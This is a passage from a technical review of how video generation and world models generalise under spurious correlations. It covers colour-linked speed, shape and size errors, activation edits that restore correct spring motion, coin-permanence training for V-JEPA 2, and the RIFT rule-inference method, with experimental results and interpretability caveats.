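| Colour and speed | Colour | Speed | Large changes in speed | Large changes in speed |
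| Size and speed | Size | Speed | Usually kept both | Usually kept both |

(A dash means that Kang and colleagues report no such test.)

The reported order of priority is colour, then size, then speed, then shape. All six comparisons fit this order, but that is not very surprising. Six comparisons with two possible winners each have 64 possible outcomes, and 24 of those would fit some order of four attributes. The large number of tests shows how reliably a trained network behaves with one particular pairing, but not whether another pair of colours or shapes would give the same result.

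Kang and colleagues suggest that the low rank of shape may explain why general video generators often fail to preserve objects' shapes. That is possible, but general footage shows most shapes in many colours, so colour and shape rarely conflict there as they do by design in these tests.

### Where the order comes from

The order might reflect the diffusion transformer, the compressor that supplies its input, or the particular values that Kang and colleagues chose.

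The same attributes won in the tests with CogVideo's compressor, which is evidence against the results being a quirk of the original compressor. But these tests cover only three of the six pairs. They support ranking colour and size above speed, and speed above shape, but don't show whether colour would still beat size. Both compressors also learned to reproduce pictures, so they may share a tendency to give some visual changes more weight than others.

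The results depend on the sizes and speeds chosen. The 202 tests of colour against size used only two radii, 0.7 and 1.4. When training instead included red balls of various small sizes and blue balls of various large sizes, the model kept a large red ball close to its correct size. When training covered ranges of sizes and speeds, the model usually preserved both the size and the speed of a ball with a new combination of the two, and favoured size only slightly, mainly at the extremes. In tests of colour against speed, however, slow blue balls still moved much faster than their opening frames showed, because the blue balls in training had been fast. Wang and colleagues found a related conflict between colour and motion in videos of masses on springs.

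Kang and colleagues repeated the colour-versus-size and colour-versus-speed tests using only red balls. Sizes and speeds then stayed accurate, even at the extremes. The shifts in size and speed therefore come from their link with colour, not from a general inability to preserve them.

The researchers explain the order by suggesting that the model preserves the features that would change the picture most if altered. Recolouring a ball changes every pixel on its surface, whereas turning it into a square changes only the pixels near its edge. They use pixels as an illustration, but they mean the size of the change as a distance in the compressed latent space.

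They tested this idea by replacing the square with a ring. Turning a ring into a ball of the same colour means clearing the band and filling the hole, which changes many pixels. The model no longer kept the colour every time. It sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. This supports the idea that the amount of visual change matters, and it means that the model's priority of colour over shape is not fixed.

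Counting pixels does not explain all the results, however. One model was trained on small red balls and large blue balls, then given a small blue ball. In the simulator's units, the small balls have a radius of 0.7 and an area of about 1.5, and the large balls have a radius of 1.4 and an area of about 6.2. Turning the small blue ball red would change an area of about 1.5, while enlarging it would change an area of about 4.6. The small red ball is therefore the closer training example by pixel count, but the model enlarged the ball and kept it blue. For speed, the pixel difference depends on how much of the clip we compare. Two balls that start together at speeds of 1.0 and 4.0 overlap heavily in the first three frames and have separated completely after a second.

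Distances in the latent could differ from these, but Kang and colleagues did not measure them. Until someone does, the order describes the results for the colours, shapes, sizes and speeds tested, and can't reliably predict the outcome for others.

### A ball's height as part of its identity

A model of a very different design also linked attributes that its training videos never separated. In *Render, Don't Decode*, Nzoyem and Comi (2026) trained a model called NOVA on about 26,000 of the collision videos made by Kang and colleagues. NOVA represents each frame as the weights of a small network that draws it. It predicts the next frame from these weights, called the state, and four numbers that describe the change from one frame to the next, called the action. The design is meant to put objects' appearance in the state and their motion in the action.

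Nzoyem and Comi tested the separation by swapping states between videos. They let NOVA generate five frames of a clip, then replaced its states with those from another clip. The balls took on the new colours and sizes, but they also jumped to the height of the balls in the other clip. If the states contained only appearance, the balls should have continued along their old paths.

In the collision videos, balls move only horizontally, so a ball's height stays constant throughout a clip, just as its colour and size do. Nzoyem and Comi suggest that NOVA therefore encoded height as part of the ball's identity. They have not tested this explanation, but they propose doing so by adding rotated videos to the training set. If the explanation is right, training on balls that also move vertically should lead the model to treat height as a position.

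The result is a good example of underspecification because the unintended rule is reasonable. Nothing in the training videos marks height as a position and colour as a property. NOVA predicts ordinary collision clips well even though it treats height as a property, and the mistake shows only when someone edits its internal state. The model could make this mistake without having copied an example, because learning which quantities stay constant within a clip would lead to the same mistake.

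### A direct comparison with the nearest training value

If a model copies the closest training value, we can calculate exactly what it should produce and compare that with its actual output. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* for diffusion models that generate still images of simple shapes. They trained each model from scratch and gave it the desired property as a number.

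In the size experiment, the training circles had radii from 5 to 20 pixels, and the test required circles with radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30. The baseline always uses the nearest radius in the training range, so for a requested radius of 25 it would draw a circle of radius 20, which covers 64% of the correct area. A generated circle counts as correct if its overlap with the true circle is at least 90% of the total area the two cover.

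Inside the training range, the models drew nearly every circle correctly, including at radii between the trained ones. Outside that range, they drew 51.5% of circles correctly, compared with 7.1% for the baseline. All three training runs succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 upwards. Even where the models failed, their circles overlapped the correct ones better than the baseline's did, except at a radius of 1 pixel, where the models drew nothing.

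The models extended the trained pattern slightly beyond the training data before it broke down, so their failures did not look like copies of that data. Very large circles became squarish, and circles requested far outside the training area usually landed just beyond its edge.

For arrows pointing in different directions, how well a model handled angles outside its training range depended on chance. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on angles from 45° to 315°, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. All ten were accurate inside that range. Outside it, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training data. Some drew X-shaped blobs there instead of arrows. Kang and colleagues did not repeat their conflict tests in this way, so their results can't show how much the outcome would vary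 between training runs.

Models do copy the nearest training value under some conditions. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on position and rotation together, using only four angles spaced 90° apart, the models drew nearly every arrow with an unfamiliar angle at the closest of the four. These models also received the angle in a form that didn't show that 0° and 360° are the same direction. Sparse data and the form of the input may both have contributed to the copying.

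Compression may matter too, since the ball models work on compressed video. When Sethi and colleagues trained on compressed images, accuracy on unfamiliar sizes fell from 51.5% to 7.1%, no better than the baseline. Dividing the compressed image into 64 blocks instead of 16 raised accuracy to 36.1%. At a higher resolution, a compressed model with 64 blocks did about as well on size as models working on pixels. Much of the loss may therefore come from dividing the image too coarsely.

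These experiments do not rule out copying in the ball models, because they use still images and give the models the size or angle directly, whereas a video model has to infer a ball's speed from its opening frames. But copying explains some of the ball results poorly. The largest OOD error in the scaling tests was below the rough estimate for a model that always used the nearest trained speed. And a large red ball that shrinks only slightly matches no training example, because all the red balls in training were small.

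Training examples pull the models' predictions towards familiar values and combinations. This effect ranges from complete, as when every blue ball became a square, to barely noticeable, as when a red ball shrank a little. Its strength seems to depend on how consistently the training data link two attributes. In the colour and shape test, each shape appeared in only one colour. Sethi and colleagues varied the number of colours per shape while keeping the total at about 15,000 images. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, their models correctly drew about 40% of the combinations missing from the training data. With four colours the figure was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. A model that could only copy whole training examples would have scored zero in every case.

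## Red and blue springs: when colour predicts speed

Colour took priority over speed in the ball experiments, but a network that moves a slow blue ball too fast may still have an unused ability to move it at the correct speed. Wang and colleagues tested for such an ability using a coloured mass on a spring instead of a ball.

The mass swings from side to side about a resting point, and its displacement at time t is

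x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

A is the size of the swing, φ sets where in the swing the mass starts, and ω is the angular frequency in radians per second. One full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. In the training videos, red masses had frequencies of 2.2 to 3.0, so a full swing took about 2.4 seconds. Blue masses had frequencies of 5.2 to 6.4, so a full swing took about 1.1 seconds. Half of the 2,048 videos showed slow red masses and half showed fast blue ones, so the model never saw a fast red mass or a slow blue one in training.

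The intended rule is that the mass keeps oscillating at the frequency seen in the opening frames. The training videos also fit the rule that red masses oscillate slowly and blue ones quickly. But colour only identifies a range of frequencies. Two red masses with frequencies of 2.2 and 3.0 drift about two fifths of a cycle apart over the 3.2 seconds that the model has to generate, so a model that used only colour would do badly on its own training videos. It also needs the observed motion to put the mass in the right place. The model could therefore learn an unintended rule that uses colour to narrow the range of frequencies and the observed motion to work out the rest.

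The main model has 488 million trainable parameters in 30 layers, slightly more than the largest ball model. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and takes 20 steps to generate each clip of 129 frames at 20 frames per second. One version of the model is conditioned on the first 65 frames, in which even a slow mass completes more than a full swing. For the other version, Wang and colleagues painted over the first 57 of these with plain background, so only 8 show the mass. In those 8 frames, a slow mass completes about a seventh of a swing and a fast one about a third. These few positions are enough in principle to determine ω, because the acceleration of a mass on a spring is always −ω² times its displacement and the resting point is the same in every video.

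### Two speeds and eleven colours

For the test, Wang and colleagues took 64 opening motions, half slow and half fast, and rendered each in eleven colours from red through purple to blue. Everything else stayed the same, including the starting noise. They used 15 models trained on the 8-frame videos from different random starting weights, which gave 10,560 clips. A tracking program found the mass in each generated frame without using its colour and fitted an oscillation to its path.

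Changing the colour seems to move some clips from one speed band to the other, rather than shifting the speed gradually. A slow opening motion usually stays slow when the mass is close to red, and a fast one usually stays fast when the mass is close to blue. As the colour moves away from the one usually paired with the opening speed, some clips jump to the other band. If colour alone set the speed on a gradual scale, a purple mass would swing at about 4.2, halfway between the two bands, whatever its opening frames showed. Some clips do land in the gap between 3.0 and 5.2, and the models differed a good deal in how often this happened.

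Three of the models, examined more closely, followed colour in 67 of the 192 cases where colour and motion fully conflicted, or about a third, so colour did not automatically override motion as it had in the ball tests. Wang and colleagues then changed only the colour of the mass in those 67 failures, from red or blue to purple. In 50 of them, the model then followed the observed motion. In twelve the speed fell in the gap, in one the mass still moved at the speed of the original colour, and in four the model did something else. The effect varied widely. For fast masses in one of the models, the change to purple fully corrected only one failure in eight.

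Motion can also affect colour. When the opening frames show a purple mass, the generated mass tends to drift towards red if it swings slowly and towards blue if it swings fast. On a scale from 0 for one end colour to 1 for the other, the average change in generated colour between the conflicting and purple versions was 0.50 to 0.71, depending on the model and the speed. A model that kept the purple would show a change of 0.5, so motion accounts only for the excess of 0 to about 0.2. This modest effect fits the idea that the model has learned two joint patterns, slow-and-red and fast-and-blue, and that either speed or colour can shift a clip towards one of them.

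Colour affects a model's predictions less when the model is shown more of the motion. Wang and colleagues searched three 65-frame models for cases where the model clearly sped up a slow blue mass, and in two of them found none among 4,096 candidates. All three models still slowed fast red masses often enough to provide 128 examples each.

### An absent rule or an unused one

Image classifiers can fail in both ways. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks that seemed to recognise objects by their backgrounds. The networks had also learned the objects' features, but their final layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of pictures in which background and object were unrelated, corrected most of the problem. This does not always work, because in extreme cases, according to *On Feature Learning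 in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks ignore the relevant features completely and get every exception to the usual pattern wrong.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this can happen in a small two-layer network. Each input is a long list of values, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, so the network needs both. The third value matches the label in nearly every training example. The network learns this shortcut first and relies on it exponentially more as training continues. Once the shortcut classifies almost every example with confidence, little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy on the exceptions, where the third value doesn't match the label, goes to zero, even with enough data for the network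 to have learned the true rule without the shortcut present. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns both rules and keeps them in separate groups of neurons.

The two-layer network is only a loose analogy for the spring model. It suggests that the intended rule might never develop, because the spring videos contain no exceptions. But the shortcut is enough to solve the two-layer network's task, whereas colour is not enough to predict exactly where the mass will be. Only the observed motion can remove the remaining error, so training favours learning to use it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model does learn this, and that the correct motion is available inside it even when it generates the wrong one.

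### Rewriting the motion

Their evidence comes from editing the network while it generates a clip. They start with pairs of clips that have the same opening motion and the same noise. For a fast mass, the matching clip shows it in blue and the model continues its motion correctly, while the conflicting clip shows it in red and the model slows it down. They do the same with slow masses, for which red is the matching colour. They use 256 pairs for each model, half to construct the edit and half to test it.

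At a chosen layer, the network holds 1,152 numbers for each of 1,088 pieces of the opening frames. Subtracting the conflicting clip's numbers from the matching clip's gives about 1.25 million differences per pair of clips. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many numbers with a few, to find patterns that recur across pairs. Four patterns, each multiplied by its own weight and added together, reproduce most of what matters in a pair's differences, so the edit for any clip needs only four weights.

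They predicted those weights from the position and velocity of the mass at the last opening frame. Together with the frequency, these give the phase, an angle that describes how far the mass is through its swing:

θ = atan2(−v/ω, x)

Suppose a mass with a frequency ω of 5.8 is 0.08 screen widths to the right of its resting point and moving left at 0.464 widths per second. Its phase θ is 45°, because −v/ω and x are both 0.08. Each weight follows the formula μ + a cos θ + b sin θ, with one set of constants for speeding a mass up and another for slowing it down. On new clips, the formulas accounted for 83 to 89 per cent of the variation in the weights.

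To apply the edit, a program rebuilds the difference from the four predicted weights and adds it to the conflicting clip's numbers at the chosen layer, on each of the 20 steps. It does not change the numbers for the future frames at that layer, so the edit can affect the generated motion only through later layers. The researchers supply the true frequency and an instruction to speed up or slow down, but the program needs no matching clip at this stage.

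They measured success with a recovery score:

R = (ω_edited − ω_conflicting) / (ω_matching − ω_conflicting)

This R is unrelated to the rendering function earlier in the report. Suppose the model generates a frequency of 2.6 in the conflicting clip and 5.8 in the matching one. If the edited clip has a frequency of 5.6, R is (5.6 − 2.6)/(5.8 − 2.6), or about 0.94. An R of 0 means the edit didn't change the frequency, and an R above 1 means it overshot. Wang and colleagues count a clip as recovered if R is between 0.75 and 1.25.

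| Edit | Recovered, 3 models | Recovered, 15 models | In the correct band, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference from the matching clip | 92.4% | 90.2% | 75.3% |
| Four weights from the matching clip | 87.8% | – | – |
| Four weights predicted from the motion | 85.9% | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| One average difference for every clip | – | 58.2% | 47.6% |

(A dash marks an edit that the comparison did not include.)

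The predicted weights do nearly as well as the weights taken from a real matching clip. The control in the last row adds the same average difference to every clip. It uses all 1.25 million numbers but doesn't account for where the mass is, and it still recovers more than half of the clips. A general push towards "fast" or "slow" therefore accounts for much of the recovery, and matching the push to the phase of the swing adds another 23 percentage points. The last column is stricter, since a clip can have an R of 0.8 and still fall short of the correct band.

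Wang and colleagues call the ability to change the generated motion in this way causal writability. They also found it in two other simulated systems. With coloured pendulums, the predicted edit recovered 63 of 64 clips. With falling masses, where red went with weak gravity and blue with strong gravity, it brought 61 of 64 clips to the requested gravity. Changing the colour of the falling masses had shifted the generated gravity a little but had not switched it out of the range that the opening frames indicated, so the edit corrected smaller errors in that system.

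### Why later layers are too late

The edit works only in the early part of the network. In the three models trained on 8-frame openings, the last layers where it recovered at least three quarters of fast masses were layers 4, 7 and 7 of 30. With 65 opening frames, they were layers 17, 9 and 11. Beyond these layers, the same edit at the same strength soon stops affecting the video.

The cause lies in how a transformer uses attention to move information from the opening frames to the future ones. For each piece of the clip, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the query of a piece from a future frame with the keys of the other pieces, and gives that piece more of the values whose keys match best. Once the future pieces contain the information that the motion is slow, it stays there, and editing the opening frames no longer changes much.

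Wang and colleagues confirmed this by undoing parts of a successful edit. When they put back the conflicting clip's keys, R typically fell by 0.92, which removed nearly all of the recovery. Putting back its queries made no difference, and putting back its values usually made little, though in some groups the loss was large. The mechanism differed between models. In one, the keys of a single attention head (one of nine parallel units in each attention layer) reproduced almost the whole effect, while in another the values of a single head were decisive.

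The motion information is still present after the cut-off. In that last model, Wang and colleagues multiplied the change in the one head's values by eight at the tenth layer, three layers beyond the point where the ordinary edit stops working. Of 48 fast masses the model had slowed down, 27 then swung fast. Multiplying by 16 sent most of them outside both trained bands. The amplified change worked when applied during the later denoising steps but not when applied only during the early ones.

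### From restoring a motion to having learned it

The opening frames show the fast motion, so the network still carrying it is less surprising than it sounds. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) examined this problem in models that generate human movement from text. Such a model estimates the finished movement at every denoising step. Ghorbani set out to show that the internal layers hold physical information that the estimate lacks, but mostly found that they don't. Adding a layer's activity to the estimate improved predictions of balance and of whether the body is in the air by at most 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the gain was about 0.08 early on and then faded.

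*The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that a video model's internal activity separates plausible clips from impossible ones, while a linear formula applied to the compressed clip does no better than chance. Ghorbani also rechecked this finding, but first calculated how much each part of the compressed clip changes from frame to frame. A linear formula applied to those changes picked the plausible clip in 78% of pairs, so the compressed clip did contain the information, but in a form that a linear formula could not use directly.

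The spring experiment goes further than reading information out, because the edits change the generated video. But adding the full difference to the conflicting clip's numbers makes them identical to the matching clip's, so from that layer on, the network is processing the opening frames of a fast blue mass. It then generates fast motion, as it learned to do in training. This shows that nothing else in the run forces the motion to be slow, but we already knew that the model can continue a fast blue mass. The version with four predicted weights is more impressive because it uses no matching clip, though those weights are a compressed description of the same swap from red to blue.

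The swap also tends to change the colour to the one that goes with the new motion, as it did in all 64 edited clips in the falling-mass experiment. In one spring example, the edit turned a slow red mass into a fast blue one, when the correct continuation was a fast red mass. So the edit restores the correct motion but doesn't show that the model can give that motion to a red mass.

Because the trained frequencies fall in two bands, the edits also cannot show whether a model has learned the intended rule, which is to keep whatever frequency it observes. A model that had learned only two kinds of swing, and how to join each to the opening frames at the right phase, would respond to the edits in much the same way. A target frequency of 4.2 would distinguish the two models, but Wang and colleagues tested only targets in the trained bands, and they say that the results do not establish control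 in between. Their edits to the falling masses give slightly stronger evidence. When the researchers specified a particular gravity, the edit produced it with an average error of 0.00086, in ranges 0.022 wide. This is finer control than a choice between two options, though still inside the trained ranges.

Edits can also work for the wrong reasons. An edit combines part of one internal state with the rest of another, which may produce a state that the network never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Such a state may be harmless because the difference doesn't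 affect later layers, or it may affect them through connections that normal inputs don't activate.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can change a model's output through a connection the model wasn't using, and so appear to have found a feature that the model uses. For example, two inputs might differ by 4 units along a direction that later layers ignore, and not at all along another direction that could change the output. An edit along the diagonal between the two directions picks up the difference from the ignored one and adds 2 units to each. The output then changes, although the model used neither direction to tell the inputs apart. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely for edits to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The early spring edits were made to the residual stream,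 but the amplified edit was made to a single head.

Amplification is also suspect because it can show that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour without showing that the model uses it. Che and Li (2026) make this distinction in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, a study of a language model feature that is active when a question names something the model doesn't know. Pushing the feature far above its usual values made the model decline to answer, but values that occur naturally barely changed its behaviour. Evidence of use would come from removing the feature's value where the behaviour occurs, or from restoring it after an earlier disruption. For the springs, a direct test would be to remove the four-weight pattern in clips where the model correctly keeps a red mass fast, and see whether the mass slows down. Putting back the conflicting keys is a related test, but the researchers did this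 in clips they had already edited.

Some of the best evidence that the network has an ability it doesn't use comes from tests without edits. In the purple tests, making the colour ambiguous was enough to change the speed from wrong to right in 50 of 67 cases, with the same opening motion and noise. The network must therefore have been able to get from those opening frames to the correct band. Writability also helps predict which errors training will correct. Wang and colleagues followed 1,110 early errors, of which further training corrected 157. On average, the edit had worked at more layers for the corrected errors than for the ones that persisted, which would be hard to explain if the edits only exploited idle connections.

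The model has therefore learned to use observed motion to choose between the two kinds of swing it was trained on, and to continue the chosen one from the right position. Colour can override this ability, so the model can fail to produce the correct motion even when it is able to. It is still unclear whether the model has also learned the general rule of keeping any observed frequency. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for three large pretrained video models in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They could read speed, direction and gravity from the models' internal activity, and could edit that activity to make balls that had rolled left roll right. But they point out that they were reading physical states, not the law that connects them.

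### Grey springs first

When two rules fit the coloured videos about equally well, a model's earlier training may determine which one it learns. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, a publicly available video generator. They fine-tuned one copy directly on the videos of red and blue springs. They first trained another copy for 10,000 steps on 2,048 videos of grey springs, half slow and half fast, then fine-tuned it on the same coloured videos in the same order. After each copy had trained on the coloured videos for 10,000 steps, they tested it on 128 opening motions, each shown in the colour that conflicted with its speed.

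| Training | Follows the observed motion | Follows colour | Between the bands | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured videos only | 9.4% | 58.6% | 28.1% | 3.9% |
| Grey videos, then coloured | 80.5% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 0% |

Grey training improved the outcome for 91 of the 128 motions and made none worse. The two copies did about equally well when colour and motion agreed (96.1% and 93.8%), so an in-distribution test would have shown almost no difference between them. Wan had been pretrained on a huge variety of ordinary video, in which red things move at every speed, but a few thousand steps on the biased springs were enough to make the first copy follow colour.

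A likely explanation is that a model which already infers the frequency from the motion makes only small errors on the coloured videos, so using colour would do little to reduce them. After the grey stage, changing a mass from red to blue altered the generated frequency by a median of only 0.056. But the model still made errors at that point, especially with fast masses, so colour could still help somewhat. By the end of training, colour had gained some influence, and the model followed the observed motion about 12 percentage points more often when the test mass was grey than when its colour conflicted with the motion.

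Extra training alone does not explain the gap, because the copy without grey videos got no better between 2,000 and 10,000 steps on the coloured ones. The content of the grey videos could still explain it. They show both speeds in a single colour, so a model cannot fit them by using colour to choose the speed band. The second copy therefore saw evidence against relying on colour that the first did not. Training a third copy on the grey videos last, or on a mixture of both kinds, would show how much of the 71-point gap comes from showing the grey videos first.

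## Hidden coins and rare collisions: how the mix of training examples matters

If the content of the grey spring videos is what helped, changing the mix of training clips can change which rule a model follows. Two experiments deliberately changed the mix. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, added a missing kind of clip to a training set about coins hidden in hands. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, kept the same kinds of examples but changed how often each appeared. Neither group trained a video generator. The coin model predicts latents without turning them into images, and the most accurate collision model predicts object coordinates.

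### Finding out whether a model predicts a coin

The coin experiment uses V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into a latent, and its predictor fills in the latent for the masked parts. The predictor learns to match the latent that the encoder produces from the full, unmasked video. The model has no decoder to turn the predicted latent into a picture, so nobody can tell whether the hand holds a coin by looking at the output.

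Xie and Alanwar avoid this problem by using pairs of clips that are identical except inside the masked region. In one clip the hand reopens to show a coin, and in the other it reopens empty. The encoder processes both full clips to produce two reference latents. The predictor then fills in the masked region from the rest of the video, and the researchers check which reference its prediction is closer to. If the prediction is 0.48 from the coin reference and 0.52 from the empty one, they count it as predicting a coin.

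This forced choice can make small differences look large. In rendered scenes with a moving ball, the main version of V-JEPA 2 predicted the ball in 92% of scenes just after it went out of sight, and in none a quarter of a second later. A finer measure is

s = (d_absent − d_present) / D

where d_absent and d_present are the distances from the prediction to the two references, and D is the distance between the references. A prediction that matched the "present" reference exactly would have an s of 1. The average s fell only from 0.014 to −0.030 while the score fell from 92% to zero. A weak trace of the ball remained in the prediction, but it was no longer enough to decide the choice.

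### Two kinds of clip and three

The experiment uses real footage of hands from EgoDex and EPIC-KITCHENS, two collections of video filmed from the viewpoint of people handling objects. The researchers used a tracking program to find moments when an open hand closed and opened again, then pasted an image of a coin onto the open palm before it closed. Because the coin is an overlay, they could make several versions of the same hand movement. In the "coin-in" version, the coin is on the palm when the hand closes and when it reopens. The "never" version has no coin. In the "removed" version, the coin appears on the palm but disappears 0.8 seconds before the hand closes.

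The intended rule is that a reopened hand shows a coin if it held one when it closed. An unintended rule is that a hand that has ever held a coin still holds it.

| Clip | What the reopened hand shows | Intended rule | Unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-in | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| Never | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Removed | Empty | Empty | Coin |

The early training runs used two kinds of clip, presumably coin-in and never, and both rules fit these perfectly. Xie and Alanwar tested each stage of training on eight new hand movements from EgoDex. Only three of these lasted long enough before the hand closed to have a removed version. The results below give the number of clips in which the model predicted a coin.

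| Training | Coin-in | Removed | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only, two kinds of clip | 6 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Encoder as well, two kinds | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Encoder as well, three kinds | 8 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Encoder as well, three kinds and rendered containers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

When trained on two kinds of clip, the model predicted a coin in every hand that had lost one. Improving the encoder did not fix this. In the original model, a linear formula applied to the encoder's latent for a closed hand correctly classified whether it held a coin only 56% to 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training the encoder raised this to 73%, but the model still made the same mistake on all three clips where a coin had been removed. Adding the third kind of clip began to correct it.

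The last row adds scenes rendered from start to finish, in which a ball enters a box, misses it or leaves the frame, and some scenes with no ball. These may help for the same reason as the removed clips, since they include objects that were visible earlier but did not end up inside. The last two rows differ by only a single hand, though, so this is weak evidence that the containers were necessary.

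In the final training recipe, hand clips made up 35% of the batches. Half of these were coin-in clips, a quarter were removed clips and a quarter were never clips. The unintended rule therefore gave the right answer on three quarters of the hand clips, and the model could learn that the rule was wrong only from the removed clips.

Two models trained this way also got the removed clips right for two people whose videos they had never seen, but there were only two such clips. A larger test used 39 hand movements from filmed magic tricks, and 24 of the movements had a removed version. The models predicted a coin in 56% of the coin-in clips, 38% and 42% of the removed clips, and 26% of the never clips. V-JEPA 2 had predicted a coin in 42% of the removed clips before any of this training, so the training made little difference there. The models still predicted a coin more often for a hand that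 had lost one than for a hand that had never held one.

### The cost on a test of physical plausibility

Correcting the coin rule seems to have damaged other predictions. IntPhys-2019 tests physical plausibility with pairs of rendered clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, an object might pass behind a screen and not come out. A model passes a pair if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip. The original V-JEPA 2 passed 84.2% of the 360 pairs. The two models trained with the final recipe passed 27.2% and 30.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

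The error was higher for the *possible* clip in about seven pairs out of ten, so a score this far below 50% isn't just noise. Showing the models more opening frames raised their scores to at most 42.8% and 47.8%. An earlier version of the recipe, which did equally well on the EgoDex hands, scored 65.8%, so the size of the drop depends on details of the training.

IntPhys scores do not reliably show whether the models had stopped predicting that objects would persist. When Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, on rendered containers, its score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. It rose to an average of 88.7% even after training on rendered scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame. Exposure to rendered scenes can evidently improve the score by itself.

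Another test suggests that the hand training may have made the model keep predicting hidden objects for too long. The researchers hid a moving ball, then showed its path again, without the ball, for the last four frames. The hand-trained model still predicted the ball in 80% to 100% of scenes throughout the hidden interval. A model trained on natural video, with masks that hid a block for only part of the clip, stopped predicting the ball well before the end. Removed clips teach a model to respond when it sees an object disappear before the hand closes, but they provide no practice in using later frames to revise its predictions for a hidden interval.

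### A collision rule that appearance does not reveal

The coin clips lacked a case that would have distinguished the rules. Ordinary video may contain such cases, but only rarely. According to *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation*, a few physical interactions dominate human experience and visual data, while a wide range of irregular ones hardly appears. To study the effect of such an imbalance, Xiao and colleagues built TailWorld, a set of simulated collisions in which they control how often each rule occurs.

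In the two-dimensional scenes, a disc hits a movable round pillar. In the three-dimensional scenes, a sphere hits a movable cylinder in view of three cameras. The objects always look the same, but their mass ratio and restitution, a measure of how bouncy a collision is, vary. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) defines restitution as the speed at which an object leaves a collision divided by the speed at which it arrived, counting only motion perpendicular to the surface. If both objects are moving, it is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they approached. The elastic collisions in the earlier ball experiments have a restitution of 1, and objects that don't bounce apart have a restitution of 0.

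One clearly visible collision is enough to work out both the mass ratio of two objects and their restitution. Suppose a disc moving at 1 metre per second hits a resting pillar head-on, and the pillar is four times as heavy. With a restitution of 1, the disc bounces back at 0.6 and the pillar moves off at 0.4. With a restitution of 0.5, the disc bounces back at 0.2 and the pillar moves off at 0.3. In the second collision, the disc's velocity changes by 1.2 and the pillar's by 0.3, so the pillar must be four times as heavy. The objects approach at 1 and separate at 0.5, so the restitution is 0.5.

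Each test gives a model a demonstration video of such a collision, then half a second of a new scene that follows the same rule from a different starting state. The model has to predict the next five seconds. Nothing collides in the half-second opening, so it shows the objects' positions and speeds but not the rule. Copying the demonstration wouldn't work either, because the objects start in different places and at different speeds. Each test pairs a rule and a starting state that both appeared in training, but never together, so the tests measure combinatorial generalisation.

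The simulator computes two reference futures from the same starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and the other under a rule common in training. If a prediction is wrong, the researchers can then see whether it errs toward the common rule.

Cases with rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples. Cases with common rules make up 5% at a ratio of 1:1, 20% at 4:1 and 80% at 16:1, and other cases make up the rest. The expected number of rare examples therefore stays constant, so a model trained at 16:1 doesn't do worse on rare rules simply because it had fewer examples of them. But the share of other cases falls from 90% at 1:1 to 15% at 16:1, so a rise in error could come partly from less varied training data. The two reference futures are needed to tell this effect apart from a pull towards the common rule.

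### How RIFT weighs fit against frequency

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method called Rule Inference for Transfer, or RIFT. A separate network reads the objects' coordinates from the video, and RIFT works with these. It predicts the next position from the last two:

p(t+1) = 2p(t) − p(t−1) + b + Az

The first two terms continue the current motion at constant velocity. For example, if an object moves from 2.00 to 2.10, they put it at 2.20 next. The other two terms correct this prediction. A network learns b, which doesn't depend on the collision rule, and A, which describes how the rule affects motion in the current state. The rule itself is z, a short list of numbers. The positions in the demonstration are known, so RIFT can solve for z and then keep it fixed while predicting the new scene step by step. Because inertia is built into the formula, RIFT's success doesn't show whether a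 video model could learn inertia from pixels.

A short demonstration may not determine every number in z. RIFT therefore keeps a reference value of z for each physical setting in its training data. For each reference, it finds the z that best balances fitting the demonstration against staying near the reference. The cost that remains is E, and a lower E means a better explanation of the demonstration. RIFT then chooses the reference with the lowest value of

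E − τ log n

where n is the number of times the setting occurred in training and τ sets how much that number matters. Suppose a common setting occurred 16,000 times and has an E of 7, while a rare one occurred 1,000 times and has an E of 5. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| τ | Common setting | Rare setting | RIFT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 5.00 | Rare |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.55 | Rare |
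| 1 | −2.68 | −1.91 | Common |

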